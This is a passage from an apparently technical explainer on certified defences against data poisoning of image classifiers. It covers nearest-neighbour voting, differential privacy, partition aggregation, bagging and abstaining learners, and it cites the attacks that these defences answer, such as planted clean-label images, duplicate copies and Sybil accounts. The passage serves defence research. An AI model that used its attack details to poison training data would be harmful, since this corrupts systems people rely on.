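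Larger values of k give more protection but somewhat lower clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues found this on both datasets, and *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) reports the same pattern on MNIST.

These certificates are unusually easy to compute, since the defender only has to count votes. For classifiers with a straight boundary, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the smallest number of label changes that would flip a prediction is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. The paper calculates lower and upper bounds on that number instead.

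### Attacks on nearest neighbours

Without a large margin, nearest-neighbour classifiers are very easy to poison. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, studied an attacker who knows the training data and wants to change the labels of many inputs. With k = 1, each target input is the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its nearest training point. A point planted inside the ball becomes the target's new nearest neighbour and determines its label, so a single point planted where many balls overlap changes many labels.

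Finding the best place for even one planted point is NP-hard. The researchers placed the points one after another, using a search that improves its answer for as long as it runs. They ran two tests, one with a classifier trained on 10,000 MNIST images and the other with one trained on 6,000 recordings from motion sensors. In both tests, ten planted points were enough to change the labels of over half of 50 targets.

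Reducing each MNIST image from 784 features to 32 made the attack 12% to 26% less effective, depending on the budget, and raised the classifier's error rate by less than one percentage point. This is useful, but it gives no guarantee. The tests used k = 1, so every answer had a certified radius of 0.

### Stated confidence is not support

A neural network already attaches a number to each answer, usually called its confidence. The network calculates a score z for every label and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

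confidence in label j = e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup> / Σ e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup>

where the sum runs over all labels i. With two labels, a lead of 5.5 in the scores gives a confidence of 99.6%. The formula contains no count of training examples, so the lead may come from a thousand of them or from one.

In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment with dogs and fish, a single planted image produced that much confidence in the wrong label. The early layers stayed fixed, so the same image would have had only one vote among 11 neighbours.

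A network can also have high confidence when its training data are irrelevant to the input. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, showed pictures of letters to a network trained only on digits. Its average confidence was 33%, although none of its ten labels could be right. A network trained on house numbers averaged 52% confidence on photos of animals and vehicles.

Papernot and McDaniel proposed a score called credibility, which measures how well the training data back an answer. It takes four steps:

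1. Run the input through the network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training examples with the most similar output.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set, a few hundred labelled examples kept out of training.

The credibility of a label is the share of calibration examples that had at least as many dissenting neighbours as the image being classified. Suppose an image has 300 neighbours across a network's four layers, and 60 of them are not labelled "3". If 90 of 750 calibration images had 60 or more dissenters, the label "3" has a credibility of 90/750, or 0.12. The system gives the label with the highest credibility. Average credibility was only 6% in the tests with letters and 15% in those with animals and vehicles.

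### What happened when attackers knew

Papernot and McDaniel tested their method against evasion, in which an attacker alters the input after training, but not against poisoning. One attacker knew the defence and altered images so that the first layer's output resembled that of an image with another label. This worked on 19.6% of MNIST digits and 70.0% of house numbers. Papernot and McDaniel found it somewhat reassuring that many of the altered images would also confuse a person.

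Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built a stronger attack that moves the input towards many neighbours with the wrong label at every layer. With each pixel changed by at most a fifth of its range, the attack cut accuracy on MNIST from 98.83% to 17.44%, compared with 88.91% under the earlier attack. Most of the altered images had low credibility, so the defender could refuse to answer below a credibility of 0.1. But this cut accuracy on unaltered images to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST, and 28% of the successful attacks still got through, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility.

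This is consistent with the certificates, which cover changes to the training data and assume a fixed input. An attacker who can alter the input can move it to a place where the wrong label has genuine support.

Credibility provides no certificate against poisoning either, because the network learns from the same examples that later vote. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, training on poisoned images made an extractor give similar features to every face with the trigger. The nearest neighbours of such a face could then be the planted images, which all have the attacker's label, so that label would have high credibility.

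### Removing examples that their neighbours outvote

Defenders can also count neighbours before training. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) removes every training image whose label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. The filter is meant to stop feature collision and the polytope attack, which put planted images near a target from another class. A planted frog with the features of an airplane has mostly airplanes as neighbours, so the filter removes it. If k is more than twice the number of planted images, the planted images can't form a majority in any neighbourhood.

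The researchers first ran 16 feature-collision attacks with 50 planted images each. The neighbour filter removed 799 of the 800 planted images and 0.6% of the clean ones. A filter based on distance to the class average removed only 395 of the 800. In 102 polytope attacks with five planted images each, the neighbour filter removed all 510 planted images and 4.3% of the clean ones. All of the attacks had worked without a defence, but none succeeded after filtering.

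Peri and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter, and they called for stronger attacks that account for it. They also found that the filter became unreliable when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, because there were then too few airplanes, for example, to outvote the planted frogs. Copying the smaller class's images until all classes were the same size solved the problem.

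*Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduces a later version of the polytope attack, confirms that the filter catches every planted image once k is about twice their number. But when the planted images outnumbered the clean ones in the target's class, most of them passed. The filter also worked less well for targets that belonged to no class in the training set. With k at 50, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time on such targets. Stopping the attack completely required a k above 150, at which the filter discarded more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. This matters for face recognition, because an intruder like Carl usually has no photos in the training set whose labels could outvote the planted ones.

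Planted images can also support each other by bunching together. One of Gulciftci and Gursoy's filters for Beta Poisoning looks for this by comparing two neighbourhoods of each point, one twice as large as the other. The filter flags the point if the most common label differs between them, because the point may then belong to a small planted clump inside a larger clean group. This filter did slightly worse than the other three in their study, mostly because it flagged more clean points. An attacker with enough points could evade it by making the clump fill both neighbourhoods.

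### Differential privacy

A defender can limit the influence of each example without counting votes. Differential privacy, a method for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset, does this by adding random noise to the learning process. A learner M is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D′) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P(M(D) ∈ S)

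Changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit and usually requires more noise.

If the training sets differ in n examples, it is possible to get from one to the other by changing a single example at a time. Each step multiplies the probability by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, which gives the group-privacy bound:

P(M(D′) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>nε</sup> · P(M(D) ∈ S)

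The definition was meant for privacy, but S can be any set of models, including all those that would open the door for Carl. Suppose that training on clean data produces such a model 0.1% of the time, and that ε is 0.1. With ten planted photos, the probability of getting such a model is at most 0.27%, however cleverly Carl designs them. With 50, it is at most 14.8%. With 70, the bound is above 100%, so it gives no protection.

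Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a minimum number of changes. They describe the attacker's aim by a cost, a number that shrinks towards zero as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. To divide the average cost by τ, the attacker has to change at least

(1/ε) · ln τ

examples, rounded up. Dividing it by ten takes at least 24 changes if ε is 0.1, but only three if ε is 1.

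The researchers also attacked private learners directly. Their attacker knew the training data, the learning algorithm and the kind of noise, but not the random values the noise would take. In one test, a model with ε = 1 learned to predict the quality of red wines from 1,598 examples, and the attacker wanted it to give a high rating to one of the worst wines. Altering 100 examples brought the attacker substantially closer to this goal. The bound allows almost any result with 100 changes, so it could not have ruled this out. In general, the attacks achieved less than the bound permits. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether private learners are safer than the theory guarantees or whether the attacks were not the best possible.

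Differential privacy gives a guarantee that covers every input in advance, while a neighbour certificate is calculated for one answer at a time. But differential privacy only limits the probability that training goes wrong, whereas a neighbour certificate holds with certainty. Many practical systems use a weaker definition of differential privacy that adds a small allowance δ to the bound. The noise can also greatly reduce accuracy, as Geiping and colleagues found, and the loss may be greater for some groups than for others.

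*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to bound the effect of poison on a network without using noise or voting. The method calculates a region that contains all the weights that training could produce under any permitted change to the data. If every model in that region gives an input the same label, no permitted attack can change the answer. The region is often larger than it needs to be, so the method may fail to certify a safe answer.

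### One attacker with many accounts

Nearest-neighbour certificates are based on the number of supporting examples, which may have little to do with how difficult an attack is. Suppose the company that runs Ana's door lets people upload photos from any account and requires 9 of 11 neighbours to agree. Carl can get past this rule by uploading seven photos, either from one account or from seven. Either way, the photos all come from him, so they don't show that seven people believe he is Ana. Using seven accounts would be a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many.

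The copies can be identical. Jia and colleagues allow the poisoned training set to contain duplicates, each with its own vote. Vartanian and colleagues do too, and in their analysis an attacker who has found a good spot can plant several copies there. Under a simple majority vote among 11 neighbours, six copies are always enough. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, because an attacker can make each copy different by adding slight noise. Peri and colleagues' remedy for small classes worked because the filter likewise counted copies of one airplane as several airplanes.

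The certificates remain correct in all these cases, because they only cover attacks within the budget and Carl has exceeded it. But a guarantee against three examples gives little protection if a fourth takes him only a minute.

One response is to count sources instead of photos. The classifier could find the 11 nearest sources and give each one vote, for the label of its photo closest to the input. A vote of 9 to 2 would then withstand three dishonest sources, however many photos each uploads. The proof is the same as before, with "source" in place of "example". The proof also works for votes among separately trained models if all the examples from one source go into the same part of the data. Differential privacy can likewise treat everything from one person as a single record, though limiting the influence of that much data generally takes more noise.

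Counting sources instead of photos can show that an answer has much less support than it seemed to. If the nine photos for A came from three accounts and the two for B came from two others, A leads by seven photos but only one source, so one dishonest source could overturn the result.

Counting sources only helps if they are hard to fake. Email accounts are nearly free, while a company can check that each employee has only one account. Web domains fall in between. Counting by domain would give the 40,000 images in Carlini and colleagues' calculation only one vote per domain, but one buyer with 50 domains would still count as 50 sources. Honest sources are not always independent either, because many websites republish the same picture. Groups such as r/poison are a different problem, since their members are separate people who have agreed on what to post.

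The defender could also count support by time of collection. If each month's data had one vote, an attacker active in a single month could change only one vote, even with thousands of accounts. This would help against attacks that depend on a brief opportunity, such as a Wikipedia edit timed to get into a snapshot before moderators remove it. A defender who accepts only text that appears in several snapshots would exclude such an edit.

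The dates must come from the defender's own records, because an uploader can put any date on a photo. Even then, a patient attacker can plant a few examples every month. If the attacker has bought a lapsed domain, only copies of its content made before the purchase are safe. Older data also cannot support anything new. If the door required photos from nine different months, an employee who joined last month would have to wait several more months to get in.

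## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

A nearest-neighbour certificate fails if the attacker can poison the network used to determine which photos are neighbours. A defender can avoid this weakness by dividing the training data into separate parts and training a complete model on each. A planted example may then ruin the model trained on its part, but it does not affect the others, which can outvote the ruined one.

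### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi call their version Deep Partition Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The defender chooses a number of partitions, k, and calculates a whole number from each training example with a fixed formula, called a hash function. The remainder after dividing this number by k is the number of the example's partition.
2. The defender trains one base model on each partition, using only the examples in it.
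3. To classify an input, every base model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed list wins.

For images, Levine and Feizi's hash is the sum of the pixel values. With 50 partitions, an image whose pixels add up to 98,217 leaves a remainder of 17 and goes into partition 17. An attacker who knows this can choose the partition for each planted image by making a few pixels slightly brighter or darker. This does not weaken the certificate, which already assumes that every planted image goes where it does the most harm.

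### The proof

Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes n examples. Each example belongs to one partition, so at least k − n partitions are unchanged. The models trained on those partitions are also unchanged, so at most n votes change. Each changed vote lowers the winning label A's lead over a rival B by at most two, which happens when the vote switches from A to B. A's lead therefore falls by at most 2n.

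The certified radius is

⌊(v<sub>A</sub> − max(v<sub>B</sub> + t<sub>B</sub>))/2⌋

where v<sub>A</sub> is the number of votes for A, the maximum is over all other labels B, and the brackets mean rounding down. The value of t<sub>B</sub> is 1 if B comes before A in the fixed list and 0 otherwise, because a label that wins ties against A only has to draw level.

For example, suppose that 70 of 100 base models vote for A, 25 for B and five for other labels. Half of A's lead is 22.5, so the radius is 22. After 22 insertions or deletions, A still wins by at least 48 to 47, but a 23rd could reverse the result. The tie rule doesn't matter here, but if B had 26 votes, 22 changes could produce a tie at 48. The radius would then be 22 if A wins ties and 21 if B does.

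An altered example may move from one partition to another and change two votes, so a radius of 22 covers only 11 altered examples. This is stricter than necessary for flipped labels, because the sum of an image's pixels determines its partition, and a relabelled image stays where it was.

Identical copies are much less useful to an attacker here than in nearest-neighbour voting, where each copy has its own vote. A thousand copies of one photo have the same hash, so they affect only one base model. To reach more models, the attacker has to make the copies slightly different, which is easy.

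### Fixed partitions and repeatable training

The proof fails if changing one example can move others to a different partition. If the defender assigned photos in order of arrival, the first to partition 1, the second to partition 2 and so on, inserting one photo at the start would move every later photo to the next partition, and every vote could change. The hash that assigns an example to a partition must therefore depend only on that example.

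The same condition makes it possible to extend the method to graphs, which consist of items and the links between them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes a version that assigns each link to a partition using the features of the two items it joins, so changing a link or a label still affects only one partition.

Training must also be repeatable. Neural networks normally start from random weights and see their examples in random order, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. A model's vote could then change even though nobody had altered its partition. Levine and Feizi avoid this by sorting the images in each partition and fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They also had to correct the training code they started from, which rescaled every image using figures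 calculated from the whole training set, so one planted image could have slightly affected every base model.

Each partition has its own fixed seed. When Levine and Feizi used the same seed for every partition, the vote was less accurate in every test, by up to 0.9 percentage points, probably because the base models then made the same mistakes more often.

### Results for insertions and deletions

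Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German collection of photos of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The median certified radius in the table is the largest number of insertions or deletions at which at least half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per partition | Median certified radius | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one base model |
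|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

With 3,000 partitions, each MNIST model learns from about two images per digit and is wrong half the time. The vote is still right for 93% of test images, because the wrong votes are split among nine digits while the correct votes all go to the right digit.

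More partitions raise the largest possible radius, since a vote among k models can never certify more than k/2 changes. But each model then has fewer images to learn from, so the models disagree more and the winner's lead shrinks as a share of the votes. On MNIST, where a model can learn something useful from even 20 images, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions increased the median radius. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 reduced it from 9 to 5 and lowered clean accuracy from 70% to 56%. With 1,000 partitions there is no median radius, because the vote is wrong for more than half of the test images even without poison.

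Using more partitions has an advantage that the median does not show. When Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests, 250 partitions certified 34% of images against 20 changes, while 50 partitions certified only 19%. Some images are easy enough for weak models to agree on, and having more partitions allows these images to be certified against more changes.

Splitting the traffic sign data into 100 partitions leaves each model about nine images of each sign. The photos vary greatly in brightness, and Levine and Feizi suggest that partitions this small often lack examples of some signs in certain lighting conditions. Evening out the contrast before training helped a lot with 100 partitions but only modestly with 50.

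A radius of nine on CIFAR-10 is very small compared with known attacks. Geiping and colleagues altered 500 of its 50,000 images, which counts as 1,000 changes here. The proof cannot rule out that such an attack would succeed against the vote, but it does not show that it would.

### When only the labels can change

A dishonest labeller can mislabel images but may be unable to alter them. Levine and Feizi designed a second version of their method for this case. Because the images are trustworthy, every base model can train on all of them, as long as it uses only the labels in its own partition.

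A network first learns features from the whole collection without any labels, for example by learning to recognise how far an image has been rotated. Each base model then learns to classify from these features and the few labels in its own partition. The defender can also sort the images and assign them to partitions in turn, which makes the partitions equal in size. Flipping a label does not change the order, though this method would be unsafe if the attacker could insert images. One flip affects one vote, so the same formula now gives the radius in label flips.

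The certificates are much larger. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, the median radius was 392 flips at 89.0% clean accuracy. Each base model was right 75.8% of the time when trained with only 50 labels, compared with 23.2% when trained on 50 images alone. With 50 partitions, the median was 25 flips, the highest possible, at 90.9% clean accuracy. On MNIST, 3,000 partitions gave a median of 645 flips at 93.9% clean accuracy, and on the traffic signs, 400 partitions gave a median of 176 flips at 95.8%.

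Levine and Feizi tested an extreme case of relying on trusted images when only the labels may be poisoned. To separate handwritten 1s from 7s, they gave each of 13,007 training images its own partition. A program sorted the images into two clusters by appearance alone, and the labels were used only to determine which cluster was which digit. The resulting classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct answer could withstand 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels.

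None of these figures apply to an attacker who can change the images, such as one who plants clean-label poison or buys lapsed web domains.

An earlier guarantee against label flips, from Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2020, uses random noise instead of partitions. Their method, randomised label smoothing, gives the answer that most models would give if each learned from a copy of the data with some labels flipped at random. Since the noise already flips many labels, a few more flips by an attacker barely change the mix of training sets, and an answer with a large majority stays the same. Training all those models would take too long, but for linear classifiers Rosenfeld and colleagues could calculate the result directly. Levine and Feizi report that the median radius was 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and below 200 on MNIST, where clean accuracy was under 60%.

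### Overlapping parts

The proof for Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that each planted example switches one model's vote from A to B. An example may have less effect than that, since the model trained on it may already vote for B. Wang and colleagues took advantage of this in Finite Aggregation, which trains models on overlapping parts of the data.

The defender could cut the data into 100 pieces instead of 50 and copy each piece into the training sets of two out of 100 models. Each model still learns from a fiftieth of the data, and each planted example still reaches a fiftieth of the models. If both of those models vote for A, the example can lower A's lead by four votes out of 100, the same share as two out of 50. If one of them already votes for B, the example can lower the lead by only two votes.

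The defender can see how every model votes and work out the most that poisoning each piece could reduce A's lead. An attacker would start with the most damaging pieces, then have to move on to less damaging ones. The defender therefore adds up these reductions from the largest down, and the number it takes to overturn the lead is the number of changes the attacker needs. For the same models and votes, this number is never smaller than under the old assumption.

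On CIFAR-10, replacing 50 models with 1,600 trained on overlapping subsets of the data raised certified accuracy against ten changes to the training set from 46.4% to 50.3%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 70%, since each model had as much data as before. But the defender had to train 32 times as many models, and against 20 changes the gain was only 0.6 percentage points.

### A second round of voting

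A simple vote also discards models' scores for the labels they did not choose. A model that votes for "cat" may still score "dog" above "horse", for example. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores to hold a second round between the two leading labels, in which every model votes.

Suppose 101 models cast 41 votes for A, 30 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D. A simple vote gives a radius of 5. In the second round, the 30 models that chose C or D vote between A and B. If 24 of them vote for A, A wins by 65 to 36, and 15 votes would have to switch from A to B for B to win this round.

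But the attacker also has new ways to interfere. One is to get A eliminated in the first round by lifting two other labels above it. Each vote moved from A to C cuts A's lead over C by two and over B by one, so the attacker makes progress with both labels at once, and in this example needs at least 11 changes. Another is to replace B in the second round with a label that would do better against A. The certificate has to cover the attack that needs the fewest changes. If A easily beats C and D in a direct contest, that attack is eliminating A, and the radius is 10, twice as large as with a simple vote.

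Adding the second round to Deep Partition Aggregation requires no extra training, and it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.1 percentage points. Clean accuracy fell slightly because the second round includes models whose scores are unreliable for the image being classified.

Rezaei and colleagues report a far larger gain, of 27.7 points, for a version that trains 32 models on each of 50 partitions and averages their scores before the vote. It certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, while Finite Aggregation with the same number of models certified 19.9%. Most of the gain came from the averaging, since the second round added at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. The result is hard to generalise from, because with 16 models per partition the figure was only 27.5%, and on the traffic signs going from 16 to 32 models made almost no difference.

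### Random samples of the data

Bagging, a voting method from the 1990s, trains each model on a random sample of the data, so one example can appear in several samples or in none. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging also gives a certificate, because most small samples contain no poison.

Suppose an attacker alters 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images and each model learns from 100 images drawn at random. The chance that a sample contains no altered image is

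(1 − 100/60,000)<sup>100</sup> = 0.846

At most 15.4% of all possible samples can therefore produce a different vote. Each could switch a vote from A to B, so A still wins if its share of the votes is more than about 31 percentage points above B's. Jia and colleagues also proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the base models learn.

Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the method trains 1,000 models and estimates the vote shares from them. Because the shares are estimates, the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence for all 10,000 test images together. The classifier abstains when the estimates show no clear winner. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1% with 100 training images inserted, deleted or altered.

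Whether bagging or partitioning does better depends partly on how one counts changes to the training data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Deep Partition Aggregation with 1,200 partitions certified 92.1% of MNIST images against 100 insertions or deletions. But their convention counts altering 100 images as 200 changes, against which it certified 86.5%. Bagging therefore gave the better guarantee on MNIST against altered images. On CIFAR-10, partitioning certified over 46% of images against ten planted images, while bagging and a similar random method certified less than 40%. Wang and colleagues also object that bagging's small chance of issuing a wrong certificate grows with the number of inputs, which has no limit in an online service.

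Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replaced bagging's random sampling with a hash, which limits how many models any training example can affect. They also certified many predictions together, as Jia, Liu and colleagues did for nearest neighbours. Wang and colleagues tested such joint certificates for Deep Partition Aggregation on CIFAR-10. With 50 partitions, joint certification raised the share of predictions guaranteed to stay correct after a single change to the training data from 67.9% to 68.8%.

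### Looking inside the base models

All these certificates assume that changing one of a base model's training examples is enough to change its vote. That may be far too pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnsembleCert, a method that calculates how many label flips it would take to change each model's vote.

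Suppose nine base models vote 7 to 2 for label A over label B. The older certificate gives a radius of two flips, because three changed votes would make B the winner. If the defender finds that the three votes easiest to change would need 40, 50 and 60 flips, the attacker needs 150 flips in total, and the radius is 149. With more labels, the attacker has to choose which models' votes to change and to which label, but a computer can quickly find the combination that needs the fewest flips.

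The difficult part is finding the number of flips for each model. For ordinary neural networks, known methods are either very slow or give numbers that are much too low. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore mainly study idealised networks with infinitely wide layers, whose behaviour follows much simpler mathematics. With two labels, written as +1 and −1, and a setting that strongly limits the influence of individual examples, the answer of such a network is the sign of

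Σ y<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>

where y<sub>i</sub> is the label of training example i and q<sub>i</sub> measures its similarity to the input. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. If the sum is 20 and its largest terms are 6 and 5, flipping the first lowers the sum to 8 and flipping the second lowers it to −2, which changes the answer. The best attack is always to flip the largest terms first, so the exact number of flips is easy to find. With more than two labels, finding the exact number for a chosen wrong label is much harder, but the researchers could calculate close lower and upper limits.

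Mohgaonkar and colleagues' best-known result comes from a variant with a different training loss. On CIFAR-10, the median radius was 219 flips with ten partitions, compared with 173 for the same kind of network with 1,000 partitions, a difference they report as 26.5%. The new certificate is no better than the older one at 1,000 partitions, because a single flip may then be enough to change a model's vote. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200.

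This does not improve on the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi had certified on CIFAR-10 with other base models. The two medians are also calculated differently, since Mohgaonkar and colleagues leave out images that the classifier gets wrong. Their comparison still shows that heavy partitioning can waste much of the base models' resistance.

They then tried a single model with no partitions. On CIFAR-10 it had some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, while a vote among 1,000 models cannot certify anything beyond 500. In their tests on several datasets, a single model had higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same type. Voting may therefore be useful mainly when the defender cannot analyse the base models.

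These results cover only label flips, and the features come from images that the attacker cannot change. The exact calculation applies only to infinitely wide networks. A real network behaves more like one as its layers get wider, but at any finite width the certificate is approximate. EnsembleCert can also be applied to networks of ordinary width by using looser limits from Abstract Gradient Training, and it still improved on the older certificate when the number of partitions was small or moderate.

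### Certifying ordinary training

Abstract Gradient Training, a method from Sosnin and colleagues, needs only one ordinary network. It calculates a region containing all the weights an attacker could produce. The simplest version keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight and widens the gap between them after every training step.

Suppose a training step changes a weight by 0.1 times the average gradient of 100 examples, and each example's gradient lies between -1 and 1. Replacing one example changes the average by at most 0.02 and the weight by at most 0.002. With 1,000 examples per step, the weight would change by at most 0.0002, which is why the method works better with large batches. But in the next step the weights are already uncertain, so the gradients of the clean examples are uncertain too, and the upper and lower limits on each weight get further apart. The method also assumes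 that the attacker can do the most damage to every weight at once, which may not be possible with any single set of planted examples.

The limits eventually become too wide to be useful, especially with long training, large networks or many labels. On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues had to reduce each image to 32 numbers to get useful guarantees against label flips. Their calculation took seconds, while Deep Partition Aggregation had to train 3,000 models. However, the vote among those models gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested.

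For larger networks, the guarantee covers only a final stage of training that adjusts the last layer or layers, and it holds only if the earlier training was free of poison. One network learned to distinguish normal from diseased retinas, and the attacker could mislabel images of a disease the network had not seen before the final stage. Each training step used 6,000 images, half of them showing the new disease. With up to about 600 wrong labels per step, the certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before this stage.

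*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the widening limits by describing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A solver searches for stronger attacks while lowering a proven upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the strongest attack found does as much damage as the bound allows, the defender knows the exact worst case and the attack that causes it. The result holds only for one choice of starting weights and one order of examples, much as Deep Partition Aggregation requires a fixed seed.

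So far this works only for very small problems. The tests used linear models and training sets of 80, 100 and 320 examples. With 100 examples, there are about 75 million ways to flip five labels, and five was the most flips for which the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack. For more flips, it still produced a valid upper bound on the damage. Methods that widen their limits step by step, as Abstract Gradient Training does, could not guarantee any correct answers on training sets this small.

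## Abstaining, and guarantees that an answer is correct

Voting certificates prove that a small attack could not have changed an answer, but the answer may have been wrong before anyone attacked. Suppose the door's classifier labels everyone "stranger", whatever photos it learned from. Poisoned examples can't change its answers, so each answer has an unlimited certified radius. If 990 of 1,000 test photos show strangers, the classifier's certified accuracy is 99% for any budget, even though it never lets Ana in.

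*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier that always answers "negative" to separate stability from correctness. An answer is stable if the poison could not have changed it, and correct if it is the input's true label. This classifier's answers are always stable, but they are wrong for every positive input. Certified accuracy measures both properties, but only as an average over test photos whose labels are already known. For a new photo taken at the door, a stability certificate doesn't show whether the classifier's answer is correct.

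Balcan and colleagues designed what they call a robustly reliable learner. For each input, it returns a label and a corruption level. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to a family of rules that the defender specified in advance and the number of corrupted training examples does not exceed the corruption level. An altered example counts as one change here, not two.

A learner that abstains on every input also meets this definition, so the number of inputs the learner can answer matters. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) explains that research on abstaining classifiers therefore measures both coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and risk, the error rate among those answers.

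### Where all low-error rules agree

Suppose each input is a number, and the 100 training points are at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The points up to 50 are labelled "no" and the rest are labelled "yes". The defender knows that the true rule is a threshold, with "no" below it and "yes" above it, and assumes that at most five points are corrupted. The true threshold is 50.5, but the defender doesn't know this.

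If at most five points are corrupted, the true threshold makes at most five errors on the training data. A threshold of 45.5 makes five errors, on the points from 46 to 50, and a threshold of 55.5 makes five, on the points from 51 to 55. Every threshold in between makes five or fewer, so any of these thresholds could be the true one. Some of them label an input of 47.5 "yes" and others label it "no", so the learner has to abstain. They all label an input of 30.5 "no", so "no" must be correct. A threshold can also move within the gap between two neighbouring points without making more errors, so the learner abstains on everything between 45 and 56.

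### Training twice for each input

The learner doesn't have to list all the low-error rules. Balcan and colleagues compute its answer with any training algorithm that finds the rule with the fewest errors:

1. Add 101 copies of the input to the 100 training points, all labelled "yes", and train. A rule that labels the input "no" would get all 101 copies wrong, so the algorithm always picks one that labels it "yes".
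2. Count this rule's errors on the original 100 points.
3. Do the same with 101 copies labelled "no".
4. Return the label with fewer errors. The corruption level is the larger of the two error counts, minus one. If the counts are equal, abstain.

For the input 30.5, the best rule that answers "yes" has its threshold just below 30.5 and makes 20 errors, on the points from 31 to 50, while the best rule that answers "no" makes none. The learner returns "no" with a level of 19, because "yes" could be right only if at least 20 points were corrupted. For 47.5, the counts are three and zero, so the level is 2, which is too low for a defender who fears five corrupted points. For 50.5, both counts are zero, so the learner abstains even if the defender is sure the data are clean.

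The 20 points from 31 to 50 are the support for "no" at 30.5, since that answer can be wrong only if all 20 of their labels are wrong. They count as support only because of the assumption about the family of classifiers. A point at 45 may be nothing like an input of 30.5, but no threshold can label 30.5 "yes" and 45 "no".

A defender can also show this support to a user. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) studies how few training points are enough to prove that a label is correct when up to b points may be corrupted. In the threshold example with b = 5, any six of the 20 points are enough. Other families of classifiers can need far more. For straight boundaries through the origin with d features, d points are always enough if nothing is corrupted, but with b corrupted points the worst case needs at least d(b + 1). With the face extractor's 512 features and five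 corrupted points, the worst case needs at least 3,072 training examples to justify one answer.

Training twice for every input takes a lot of computation, and each training run must find the rule with the fewest errors. If the algorithm returned a rule with nine errors when another had only four, the learner could claim a level of 8 when the data justified only 3. Ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee finding the best rule. Balcan and colleagues give a fast method for straight boundaries, but it assumes that the data follow a well-behaved distribution and that the attacker can corrupt only examples selected at random.

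### Why no learner can be confident more often

Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner with the same guarantee can be confident on more inputs than this one. The proof constructs a training set that two different true rules could have produced.

Suppose the true threshold is 50.5 and an attacker relabels the points from 46 to 50 as "yes". The points are now labelled "no" up to 45 and "yes" from 46 on. If the true threshold were 40.5, an attacker could produce the same data by relabelling the points from 41 to 45 as "no". Both attacks change five points, but the correct label for an input of 42.5 is "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second. Because the data are the same in both cases, any learner that gave either label with a guarantee against five corrupted points would be wrong in one of them.

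The argument works for any two rules that classify the input differently and disagree on at most ten training points, which is twice the attacker's budget of five. Thresholds between 40 and 61 disagree with the true threshold on at most ten training points, so the attacker can force the learner to abstain on any chosen input between 40 and 61, but on none outside that range.

With more features, the range can cover most inputs. For straight boundaries and data spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, the share of inputs that an attacker can silence is at most

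π√d · (2η + ε)

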